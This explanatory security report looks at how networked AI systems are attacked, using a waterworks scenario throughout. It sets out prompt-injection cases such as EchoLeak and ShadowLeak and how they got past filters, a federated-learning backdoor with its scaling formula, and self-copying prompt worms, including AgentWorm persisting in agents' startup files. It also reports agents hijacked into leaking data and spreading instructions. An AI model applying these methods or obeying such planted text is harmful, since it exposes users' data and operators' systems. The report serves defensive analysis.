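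A jammer that transmits constantly is fairly easy to locate. *CSI Simulation* (2026) lists other standard types, including reactive jammers, which transmit only when they detect traffic. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) describes an experiment in which a jammer used the network's own traffic analytics to time its transmissions. O-RAN networks can share these analytics with outside software, and a malicious recipient passed them to the jammer, which then transmitted only when the network was likely to be busy.

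### Fooling a model that processes radio signals

Jamming drowns out a signal, but a model that takes the radio signal itself as input can be vulnerable to a subtler disturbance. Such models can, for example, detect interference, recognise a device by quirks in its transmitter, or sense how people move from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi. The dosing model instead receives its readings as digits with error checks, so a slight disturbance either leaves them intact or makes the receiver discard the message.

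*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) describes an over-the-air attack on a movement-sensing model. Each Wi-Fi packet starts with a known pattern, which the receiver uses to work out how the room has distorted the signal. A moving person changes the distortion, so a model can learn to recognise activities from it. The researchers consider this sensing a privacy threat, so they made the router alter the pattern to mislead the model.

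In a live test with real radios, the attack succeeded more than half the time, while 99.7% of packets still got through. The disturbance was fairly strong, at −4 decibels relative to the pattern, or about 40% of its power. Kim and colleagues needed no information about the model, but they controlled the router that sent the signal. An attacker without that control would have to add the disturbance from a separate transmitter.

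*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) reports that an attack from a separate transmitter can work. The target was a model that identifies a signal's modulation, the way a radio wave encodes data. When the researchers moved from simulation to real radios four feet apart, the model's accuracy dropped by 5.4% on clean signals and 3.7% on disturbed ones, so the real channel didn't protect the model, at least at that distance. However, they had synchronised the two radios' clocks by cable, which an attacker without physical access couldn't do. In their simulations, enough background noise completely cancelled the effect of the general-purpose disturbances that are fast enough for live use.

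Many published success rates come from conditions easier than a real transmission. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, made a model misidentify the sending device in 81.7% of packets, but they added the disturbance directly to the model's input in software. A transmitted disturbance fades and bounces off walls on its way to the receiver. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) found that a disturbance designed for the path to one receiver affects only that receiver, although a common disturbance for several receivers is possible. In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026), the damage from a disturbance at −6 decibels, about a quarter of the signal's power, varied substantially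 with conditions along the path, which were simulated.

Simulation results can also mislead defenders. *CSI Simulation* cites models for locating radio devices whose error grew from 25 metres on synthetic data to 184 metres on real measurements. It also cites a warning that jamming detectors tested on simulated jamming may fail on real jamming. For now, over-the-air evasion looks feasible at short range, especially for an attacker who controls the transmitter, but the evidence that a distant attacker without that control could do it is much weaker. Jamming would be simpler for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a link.

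### When the wireless link is the safer one

Replacing a radio link with a cable doesn't always make a system safer. Some older industrial protocols, such as the basic version of Modbus, carry readings and commands with no check on who sent them, because their designers trusted everyone on the cable. If the waterworks' cabled sensors use such a protocol, an intruder in another country who takes over one office computer may be able to send the controller false readings. An attacker at the fence can't do the same by radio if the wireless sensors encrypt and authenticate every message.

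| What the attacker tries | Cable without authentication or encryption | Radio link with both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting into position | Needs access to the cable or a machine on the network, possibly from far away | Needs to be within radio range |
| Reading the sensor data | Possible | Not possible without the key, though sizes and timing remain visible |
| Sending false readings | Possible | Not possible without the key |
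| Resending old readings | Possible | Not possible if the receiver checks a counter or time stamp |
| Stopping the readings | Possible | Possible, by jamming |

The protected radio link is safer than the unauthenticated cable against forged readings, so a scale that rates every wireless link as riskier than every internal cable would rank these two incorrectly. The cable may still be better against lost readings, since a jammer outside the fence can't affect it. If the controller switches to a safe preset dose whenever the readings stop, jamming is mostly a nuisance, and the protected radio link is the better choice. If the plant can't run safely without continuous readings, the operator would do better to keep the cable and add authentication to it.

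## Is an AI system safer on an internal network than on the internet?

Anyone on the internet can try to connect to a server with a public address. Addresses on an internal network normally work only from inside, so an outsider first has to get a message or program into the network, or go through another machine that can reach it. How much protection this gives depends on what outsiders try, which researchers have measured fairly well for exposed AI systems but hardly at all for internal ones.

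### Counting exposed AI systems

In July 2026, the scanning company Censys found AI-related software at 267,915 internet addresses, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*). The count covers 44 products. The most common is n8n, found at 113,926 addresses, a workflow automation tool that can connect AI agents to other services. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) also mentions more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people host themselves. OpenClaw had no control panel before January 2026, so it could account for about half of the growth.

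*Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company of the same name scans the internet. Its machines send short connection requests across all of IPv4, the older and still standard system of internet addresses, and record which addresses answer. Each address has over 65,000 numbered ports, any of which can lead to a different service. Censys tries about 200 common ports every day and takes nine months to cover every port. It then exchanges a few messages with each service that answers and identifies the product from the replies. The company estimates that it sees 97% of services on the 100 most popular ports at any given time, but only 62% across all ports.

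A raw count of exposed systems can include many that a stranger couldn't use. In September 2025, Censys found Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, on 21,100 machines. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) identifies about half of these as probable honeypots (decoy servers that researchers set up to watch attackers) because they appeared to run dozens of unrelated services at once. The researchers sent two simple questions to the remaining 10,600, and about 1,500 answered at least one. That is one in fourteen of the original count, though some of the servers that didn't answer may just have been slow.

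Exposure therefore doesn't prove that a system is open to strangers, let alone that someone has broken into it. About 77,000 of the n8n servers run versions with a recently disclosed critical flaw, but Sabin notes that the findings don't show whether attackers could exploit those installations.

The totals are also uncertain. In a preview of the same report, Censys (2026) gave over 294,000 addresses for 43 products, up from about 183,000. Both figures are roughly a tenth higher than in the final report, but the growth is almost the same, so the trend is better evidence than either total.

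Academic scans differ from Censys's by much more than a tenth. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 320,102 services running 15 products in April 2025, nearly twice what Censys counted for 44 products six months later. It counts 155,423 Ollama servers, against Censys's 21,100. It seems unlikely that most Ollama servers disappeared in those six months. The researchers used a different search engine, FOFA, which may recognise products differently or keep servers in its index after they have gone. The choice of products also affects the totals. An earlier version of the study, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks in its total, although Jupyter is a general programming tool.

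Hou and colleagues also tested a sample of the services, all of which had public addresses, by sending requests without logging in. Ollama servers responded to over 35% of these requests. Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often put in front of Ollama, responded to less than 0.1%.

Other researchers have scanned for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools such as databases. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 7,973 live servers from 28,715 candidates and found that 40.55% offered their tools without any login. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, a common login standard. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a server without OAuth can use another kind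 of login. Nearly 70% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found also lacked OAuth, but many of those required a fixed key or token instead.

Many of these servers may hold nothing valuable. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had vanished three days later. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. However, one that its owner had meant to be an internal service gave anyone access to over 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

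### What attackers do to exposed systems

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four fake Ollama servers for 84 days and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. That is nearly 870 per server per day, although much of the total came from a few senders. About 79% of the requests asked only for the software version or the available models. More than half of the prompts were simple sums such as 7 times 8, presumably to check for a working model. A much smaller number were clearly hostile. Some senders tried to read files of passwords and keys, and others tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software.

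Some attackers want the model itself, or at least free use of it. Techzine reports that Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys in December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar traced a campaign to a marketplace that resold access to other people's AI systems at 40 to 60% below the normal price. Attacks began within hours after a server appeared in public scan results.

In August 2026, the cloud security company Wiz published *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, which gives the results of running decoys for a wider range of AI software. Attackers exploited two ordinary server flaws in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to AI models. One was a login check that accepted any token. The other was a test function that ran any command a user entered, which attackers used to install a cryptocurrency miner.

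Wiz also saw an AI-specific attack. Attackers prompted AI agents to run a command that made the server contact a machine the attackers controlled, so they could tell that the prompt injection had worked even if the agent's reply revealed nothing. Successful sessions again ended with a miner. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, so it inferred them from the commands the agents ran and from known attacks of this type.

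Also in August, Microsoft described three break-ins it had investigated, none of which began with an AI-specific attack. They involved a LiteLLM gateway, a document search system called RAGFlow and a workflow tool called Kestra. Microsoft concluded with high confidence that the intruders probably got in through the exposed server software each time, although it couldn't tell which flaw they had used in RAGFlow.

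Ordinary flaws therefore account for most of the known damage, but not necessarily most of the traffic. Elzer and colleagues' decoys received 4,148 prompts asking about the model or the system it ran on, but only about a hundred requests that used file paths or web addresses in place of a model's name. Many of the prompts just asked which model was answering, while others tried to extract passwords or earlier conversations. Nineteen asked for dangerous content such as drug recipes. The researchers saw no indirect prompt injection.

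Decoys attract people who attack whatever they find, so they provide little evidence about attackers with a particular target. Their design also makes them underrepresent some AI-specific attacks. Nobody needs thousands of queries to copy a model anyone can download for free, and a decoy has no employees whose assistant might read a planted email. The large extraction campaigns against Claude, for example, went through customer accounts on a commercial service and would never have shown up on a fake Ollama server.

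### Why one gateway can expose many systems

A company that uses models from several providers gets a secret key from each. Software that presents a key can use that provider's models, and the provider charges the company's account. Many companies store the keys in a gateway such as LiteLLM, because copying every key into every application would be hard to manage. Applications send their requests to the gateway, which adds the right key and forwards each request to the provider.

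Keeping keys in one gateway makes it easier to control spending and replace keys, but whoever breaks into the gateway can get all of them. A gateway may also hold database passwords, permissions for the company's cloud account and connections to internal tools. Censys found that the number of exposed LiteLLM servers had nearly doubled in nine months. n8n servers, which are far more numerous, also store credentials because their workflows have to log in to the services they connect.

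In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the intruders ran commands on the gateway and read keys and a database password from its running process. They used the password to log in to a separate database server and copied more credentials, including keys the gateway had issued to its users. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner and a way to get back in later. They didn't need to exploit a flaw in the database, because it was set up to accept anyone with the gateway's password.

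The other two cases involved RAGFlow and Kestra. In RAGFlow, the intruders altered the program to send them a copy of every new provider key that someone entered. In Kestra, the intruders reached the software that manages containers, which are separate compartments for programs on one machine, and read secrets from the neighbouring containers.

Suppose the waterworks' head office ran a gateway with keys for three model providers, a password for the dosing records and access to the company's email. An attacker who broke into the gateway would gain access to all five. The provider keys would also work from the attacker's own computer, so the company would have to cancel every key as well as unplug the gateway. Moving the gateway to the internal network beforehand would hide it from internet scanners, but an attacker who got inside that network would gain just as much by breaking into it.

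### Reaching a system with no public address

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw of the same name in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. Only employees could query Copilot, but anyone could email them. An attacker could send an email containing instructions worded like an ordinary business request. If an employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email, the instructions could make it put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's program would then try to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

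The attack had to get past several safeguards. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions did not catch the wording, and its filter for outside links missed one way of writing them. The program also refused to load images from unapproved sites, but an approved Microsoft service could fetch the attacker's address for the program. The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it. Microsoft fixed it in May, before the flaw became public in June, and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

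Copilot runs in Microsoft's cloud, not strictly on an internal network, but outsiders couldn't query it, which is the main protection an internal network is supposed to give. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US government's vulnerability database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both nevertheless classed it as exploitable over the network without an account.

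Willison (2025) attributes attacks like this to a combination of access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out. An internal network can limit the last of these by blocking connections to the internet, but only for traffic that crosses it. In an attack called ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the data might never have crossed the victim's company network, where a filter or monitor could have caught it.

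An attacker can also start from an office computer, for example by taking control of it when an employee opens a malicious attachment. Any internal model server that the computer can reach is then open to the same attacks as a public one. If the server has no login, the attacker can query the model as often as they like and perhaps delete it. If it has a login, they can steal the employee's password the next time the employee logs in.

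Many internal AI servers probably have no login. Ollama doesn't require one by default, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) describes how people open it to other machines without adding any protection so they can use it from a second computer. In an office, this usually opens the server to everyone on the internal network. The same setting can open a rented server with a public address to the whole internet.

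There is little evidence on how often attackers reach an AI system through an office computer. In Microsoft's cases, intruders moved from one system to another, but they started at exposed servers. The decoys of Elzer and colleagues had no internal network behind them, so attackers couldn't move from them to other systems. Still, the office-computer route doesn't depend on anything specific to AI, and intruders have long used it against other internal servers.

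An attacker can also use an exposed server to reach the internal network. Many AI tools fetch web addresses that users supply, and an attacker can supply an internal address so that the request comes from a machine trusted on that network. One visitor to the decoys tried this with several internal addresses, including the one where cloud servers get their credentials. Padilla reports that a real MCP server took 11.9 seconds to respond to such a request, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. The delay suggests that the server tried to contact the internal address, but it doesn't show that any credentials came back.

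A web browser can play a similar role. Padilla describes local MCP servers as unreachable from remote networks, which is true of servers that exchange data directly with the program that launched them and don't open a port. But some local AI services do open a port, and a web page in a browser on the same computer can try to send requests to it. Browsers generally stop the page from reading the reply, but the request alone can do damage, for example by deleting a model. Decoy servers can't show how common this is, because nobody browses the web on them.

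Finally, operators sometimes install malicious software themselves. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in January 2026 attackers published n8n add-ons that looked like legitimate integrations, and that at least eight of them stole credentials. An operator could install one on an internal n8n server as easily as on a public one.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What else has to go wrong |
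| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct connection | The server's public address | The server has no login, or its software has a flaw |
| Email or document | A way to get text in front of the assistant | The assistant retrieves the text and obeys it; for theft, it also has a way to send data out |
| Infected office computer | Control of one machine inside | That machine can reach the AI system, which has no login or a login the attacker can steal |
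| Exposed server as go-between | A public server that fetches addresses supplied by strangers | The server can reach internal addresses, and the systems there trust it |
| Web page | An employee who opens the page | A local service listens on a port and accepts requests without checking who sent them |
| Malicious add-on | An operator who installs it | The add-on can read stored credentials and send them out |

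### What an internal network filters out

Almost all the requests that Elzer and colleagues recorded came from strangers trying addresses across the internet, and none of those could have directly reached a server on a properly closed internal network. The operator of an internal server also has more time to fix a newly discovered flaw, since attackers can't start trying to exploit it within hours. Attacks that need thousands of queries become harder too, because an outsider has to take over a machine inside the network and keep control of it, unnoticed, until the last answer arrives.

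The boundary gives much less protection against attacks carried in material that the company lets in on purpose, such as email, documents and software. It also can't make up for missing logins once an attacker is inside. A public server with a sound login and up-to-date software may well be safer against that attacker than an internal server with neither. Segmentation can limit which internal machines can reach the server, but a company that assumes its internal network is safe may not set it up.

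Keeping the waterworks' two AI systems internal would protect the dosing model much more than the head office's email agent. The dosing model reads no text and has no tools, so an outsider who can't connect to the controller has to go through another machine or tamper with the sensors, the data or the updates. The email agent has to read messages from strangers to do its job. Putting it on the internal network would stop strangers from querying it, but they could still email it.

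## How can one compromised node endanger the others?

An attacker who takes over one node of a networked AI system can attack the others through traffic they normally accept from that node. This traffic consists of model updates in federated learning, and of messages, files and shared notes among AI agents. The attack can work even if the other nodes' software has no flaws and every message carries a valid signature, because the compromised node did send it.

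### Replacing a shared model

In each round of federated learning, m of the n participants train the current shared model, G, on their own data. Each sends the server the difference between the resulting model, L, and G. The server then adds a fraction of the combined differences to the shared model:

new G = G + (η / n) × [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (L_m − G)]

The setting η controls how far the model moves in each round. If all forty waterworks take part every time and η is 1, the new model is the plain average of their forty models.

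Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that one participant can undo the averaging. An attacker who wants the shared model to become X submits an exaggerated version of it:

G + (n / η) × (X − G)

The server multiplies the difference by η / n, which cancels the exaggeration. The new shared model is then X plus the honest participants' contributions. Late in training, those contributions are small and tend to cancel each other out.

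Suppose one weight in the dosing model is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.70. If the attacker reported a change of 0.20, averaging across the forty plants would reduce it to 0.005. The attacker instead reports a change of 8, forty times as large, which moves the weight by 0.20 after averaging. If each of the other thirty-nine plants reports a change of 0.01, the weight ends up at about 0.71. The attacker does the same for every weight in the model.

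X could be a model that normally doses chlorine correctly but adds far too much when very cloudy water arrives at a high flow rate, as happens after a storm. A storm would eventually trigger this backdoor without anyone tampering with a sensor, possibly in several towns on the same day. A mechanical stop on each pump would still cap the dose.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image test, 100 participants trained a model to recognise objects, and the server picked ten of them in each round. A single attacker, picked once, made the shared model mistake cars with a chosen feature, such as a racing stripe, for birds. Right after the attack, the model made this mistake almost every time, while its accuracy on other images stayed the same. In another test, about 80,000 participants trained a model to predict the next word in a sentence, and eight attackers averaged a 50% success rate. Attackers who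 corrupted only their training data needed far more participants for a similar effect. The paper's introduction puts the number at 400, but its results give 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000.

The backdoors faded as honest participants kept training, though even a weak one lasted for more than 20 rounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may vanish over time, and describes model replacement as less realistic in practice. A server that looks at individual updates could also notice the attack, because a change of 8 stands out when everyone else reports 0.01.

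### Limiting one participant's influence

Robust aggregation limits how much a few bad updates can change the combined result. The simplest method is to cap the size of each update. If the server cuts every reported change to at most 0.05, the attacker can move the average by only 0.00125 per round. Moving the weight by 0.20 then takes 160 rounds, even if no honest plant pulls it back. That is more than thirteen years if the plants train together once a month, but less than a week if they train hourly. A backdoor for a rare situation suits this slow approach, because honest plants have few readings that would correct it.

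The server can also take the median of the reported changes instead of the average. If the thirty-nine honest plants report changes between −0.02 and 0.03, a single change of 8 can't push the median outside that range. But the median also ignores honest outliers. A plant that draws peaty water from a moorland river may need changes that no other plant reports, and the shared model would never learn them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that medians greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when participants' data differ, and learning from different data is the main reason to use federated learning.

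Some defenses can even help the attacker. Krum, an early one, keeps the single update closest to the others and discards the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that it made their attack stronger. If an attacker can make a harmful update look typical, Krum may select it, and then no updates from honest nodes dilute it.

### What an update reveals

The plants keep their raw data, but their updates still reveal something about it. Suppose the dosing model simply multiplied each reading by a weight and added a constant b. If a plant trains for one step, of size r, on one set of readings, and the model's error on them is e, the changes are:

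change in b = −r × e

change in the weight on reading x = −r × e × x

Dividing the change in the weight by the change in b gives x. For example, if b changes by 0.02 and the weight on flow changes by 0.06, the flow reading was 3. A training step on many readings reveals only their weighted average, so a plant that trains on a whole month of data reveals much less about any particular hour. Updates to neural networks are harder to reverse, but an attacker can search for data that would have produced them.

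Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. In a common version, each pair of plants agrees on a random number, which one plant adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each update then looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel in the total.

This also hides the attacker's change of 8, because the server can't compare updates it can't read. A plant could prove cryptographically that its hidden update is below a size limit, but the proof would not rule out a harmful update of normal size. Another option, differential privacy, caps each participant's influence and adds random noise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that it only partly blocked their attack and made the model less accurate at its main task.

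For the forty waterworks, a bad dose would probably do more harm than a leaked flow reading, so the server should be able to inspect each update. A company that trains on people's private messages might reasonably decide otherwise. Either way, these defences depend on the server being trustworthy. An attacker who controls it can send all forty plants any model they like, without having to exaggerate an update.

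### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker who reaches only one agent with an indirect prompt injection can still spread the planted instructions to others. If the instructions include an order to repeat the whole text in the output, a second agent that reads that output can follow them too and pass them on.

Suppose the waterworks' head office adds two agents behind the one that reads email. One plans maintenance from the email agent's summaries, and the other orders parts and can log in to the plant's maintenance account. Outsiders can't write directly to the ordering agent, but an attacker who wants access to that account could put instructions in a supplier's email. The instructions could reach the planning agent in a summary, and then the ordering agent in a work order.

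In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated this with email assistants. They named their self-copying prompt Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. The assistants stored incoming email and looked up relevant messages when they wrote new ones. If an assistant looked up the infected message, the prompt could make it copy both the prompt and private information from other messages into the new email. The private information went to whoever received that email, not to the attacker. The recipient's assistant then stored the email.

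The researchers built the assistant themselves and tested it on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. When the assistant looked up 20 messages for each reply, it retrieved the worm, copied it exactly and leaked information in about one email in five. An assistant that wrote ten emails a day would infect about two others a day if all the recipients also had vulnerable assistants. In a separate test where the assistant always received the infected message, the worm's prompt survived more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh handover, but only 40 to 80% of the time by the twentieth.

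These tests left out the people who normally read a draft before sending it and might notice a block of strange instructions. The copying also makes the worm easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares the model's output with its input. It caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that the study showed such a worm is feasible, not that one had spread on public email systems.

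In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested a chain of agents in which one read a document and the others summarised, edited and rewrote the result. When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, planted instructions that didn't copy themselves often failed to get beyond the second agent. Self-copying instructions got further, though their success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full history. In longer chains with a shared history, however, instructions to steal data worked slightly better when they didn't copy themselves, probably because each agent had less to do. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, was compromised less often than GPT-3.5 but carried out the instructions more reliably once compromised.

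Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 and all 50 in the largest by about turn 11. The spread depended on a trick that made the agents' memory system rate the prompt as highly important. Without it, the agents stopped recalling the prompt and the infection died out after three turns.

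As a defence, the researchers labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%. Combined with a mark that set agents' text apart from the user's, it blocked every attack. However, all the attacks were written by hand, and an automated search might find one that gets through.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a manipulated image instead of text. Each agent kept an album of recent images. An infected agent tended to pick the manipulated image and show it to its partner, which saved it. In a simulation of one million agents chatting in random pairs, nearly all had produced the harmful output before the 32nd round. A caption in the paper gives the starting point as one infected agent, but according to the text, the researchers planted the image in 1,024 agents to save computing time. By their formula,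 starting from one agent would take about 14 more rounds, even under ideal conditions for the attacker. All the agents also ran the same small open model, which the researchers had designed the image to target.

### Tests on newer agents

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, on an isolated network. OpenClaw loads a file of standing instructions each time it starts. The worm's text prompts an agent to add it to that file, and the agent then prompts others in its group chats to do the same. In 63% of 2,250 trials, the worm got into the file, carried out its task after a restart and passed itself on. This rate ranged from 40% to 84% across five models.

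The worm succeeded in 82% of trials when it arrived as an add-on, in 55% when another agent sent the text directly, and in 51% when it came from a web page. In tests of up to five handovers, the add-on version survived an average of 4.8, compared with 3.0 for the direct text. Each agent reworded the text slightly, so an order from a coordinator could end up reading like a suggestion from another agent.

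Written safety rules reduced the success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Restricting which commands an agent could run stopped the worm's task, but infected agents still passed the worm on. Only a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that discards changes to files afterwards, stopped the worm completely. It also discards legitimate changes the agent makes to its own instructions, which some users may want to keep. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had the sandbox turned on. But only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments, and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

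Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Mind Viruses*, which studied messages that spread by persuading agents to adopt an idea or carry out an action. In one test, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them an idea to spread. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5. A harmless passion for whales spread among both.

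In another test, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Instructions to delete files or install unknown software spread even among Haiku 4.5 agents, because the text presented these actions as useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of these instructions. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, so resistance didn't simply increase with capability.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to evolve messages to get past it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the self-spreading instructions. It isn't clear why written rules worked so much better here than against AgentWorm. The two studies mostly used different models, and the rules that Zhang and colleagues tested didn't mention self-spreading text. Those rules could also end up in the same file as the worm,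 where the model treated both as equally authoritative. A sandbox is safer because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Outside the laboratory, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start self-spreading messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no evidence that any had been very successful. The researchers also failed to start one on a local copy of the site, partly because the agents distrusted posts from strangers and partly because unrelated posts diluted the message. They achieved moderate spread only by adding a conventional malicious script that overwrote the agents' instructions.

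Attackers may have little need for such worms now. Agents that work as a team often share a machine, so controlling one may already give access to everything. On an open social network, an attacker can simply post the same message many times. Self-copying is most useful when the agent with the valuable access is several steps from the outside, like the ordering agent at the waterworks' head office.

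Malicious instructions can spread through files as well as messages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which instructions spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that worms can cross between different agent frameworks through stored files. It also reports that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one, because the file may contain planted instructions.

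*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to find and exploit ordinary software flaws. It spread across an isolated network of different kinds of machines. Individual break-in attempts often failed, but the copies kept trying until one succeeded. This worm doesn't need to persuade another agent, so warnings and message labels offer no protection against it.

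### Why the shape of the network matters

Epidemiologists have a standard way to estimate whether an infection will persist in a network. An infected node passes the infection along each of its links at a rate β and recovers at a rate δ, after which it can catch the infection again. Let pᵢ be the probability that node i is infected. As long as infections are rare, it changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt ≈ β × (sum of p over the neighbours of i) − δ × pᵢ

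The links can be written as an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, measures how strongly the network as a whole amplifies an infection. The infection grows if β × λ₁ is greater than δ. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the same condition as a threshold for the ratio of the two rates:

β / δ > 1 / λ₁

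If 101 nodes form a ring, each has two neighbours. When all the nodes are equally infected, each receives twice its own level of infection from its neighbours, so λ₁ is 2. If every node is instead linked to every other, each has 100 neighbours and λ₁ is 100.

In a star network with one hub and 100 outer nodes, if the hub's level is h and each outer node's is s, the hub receives 100 × s and each outer node receives h. If the network multiplies both levels by the same factor λ, then λh = 100 × s and λs = h. Together these give λ² = 100, so λ₁ is 10.

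The practical difference is large. Suppose each link passes on the infection at a rate of 0.02 per day, or about once every 50 days.

| Shape of the network (101 nodes) | λ₁ | Threshold for β / δ | Average time within which operators must clean an infected node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 2 | 0.5 | 25 days |
| Star | 10 | 0.1 | 5 days |
| All linked | 100 | 0.01 | 12 hours |

These thresholds come from a mean-field model, which treats the infections of neighbouring nodes as independent. But an infected node has often infected its neighbours already, so some of its attempts to infect them are wasted. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) explains that 1 / λ₁ is therefore only a lower bound on the exact threshold. An infection below this bound will die out, but one slightly above it may die out too, so the figures in the table are conservative.

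The threshold is least informative when nodes can't be reinfected, for example because operators fix them permanently. In a ring, the infection then spreads only outwards from where it started and stops in each direction at the first node it fails to infect. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that the expected size of such an outbreak doesn't depend on the size of the ring, and that without reinfection neither a ring nor a star has a sharp threshold.

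The network's shape had a similar effect in experiments with agents. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the infected agent message only one of the five other agents, the idea rarely reached the remaining four. But a diagram of who messages whom can be misleading. According to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), routing rules and shared memory also determine how fast a compromise travels. If 101 agents pass messages around a ring but all read and write the same notebook, they are effectively all linked, and the threshold may be much closer to 0.01 than to 0.5.

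### Where AI agents depart from the model

The standard model treats every link as always active, but an agent may talk to only one other agent at a time. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, any two agents could meet, but each had one chat per round and could catch the infection only when answering. The infection therefore died out whenever β was at most twice the recovery rate, whether there were a hundred agents or a million. For agents like these, the number of conversations each has per day matters more than the number of agents it could talk to.

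People often recover from an illness on their own, but an agent with a worm in its startup file may not. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the worm was still in the file every time. If nobody cleans the agents, the recovery rate δ is zero, and there is no threshold below which the infection dies out. The network's shape then mostly affects how long the infection takes to reach every agent.

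The same study projects how the worm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents that each have five contacts per cycle. Even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, 37 to 58% would remain infected. These projections assume that the laboratory success rates hold everywhere. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other messages and people may notice the requests.

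Agents also differ in susceptibility, and agents that run the same model tend to react alike. A network of Sonnet 4.6 agents might resist a message completely, while the same network running another model might pass it to nearly every agent. An average infection rate for a mixture of models can hide this difference. Mixing models can slow a message that works on only one of them, but Gu and colleagues infected nearly all agents in an even mixture of two models with an image designed for both.

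The message can also change as it spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues started one chain with a message about American technological dominance. Some meetings later, it had become one about how much the agents depended on their Linux software. It still spread just as well but no longer served its original purpose.

Federated learning hardly fits the epidemic model. The forty waterworks and their server form a star. If the server accepts a harmful update, every plant receives the result in the next round, so an infection doesn't have to spread from plant to plant.

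### When the other nodes contain the damage

Other nodes can also catch a compromised node's mistakes. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams of agents coped much better with random failures than a single agent did, and that adding agents and links made them more resilient. A randomly failing agent doesn't try to compromise the others, so they can use the links to correct it. But an attacker can use the same links to spread instructions, as in the epidemic model, where extra links help the infection. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) accordingly describes fully connected teams as quick to agree but vulnerable to hostile members.

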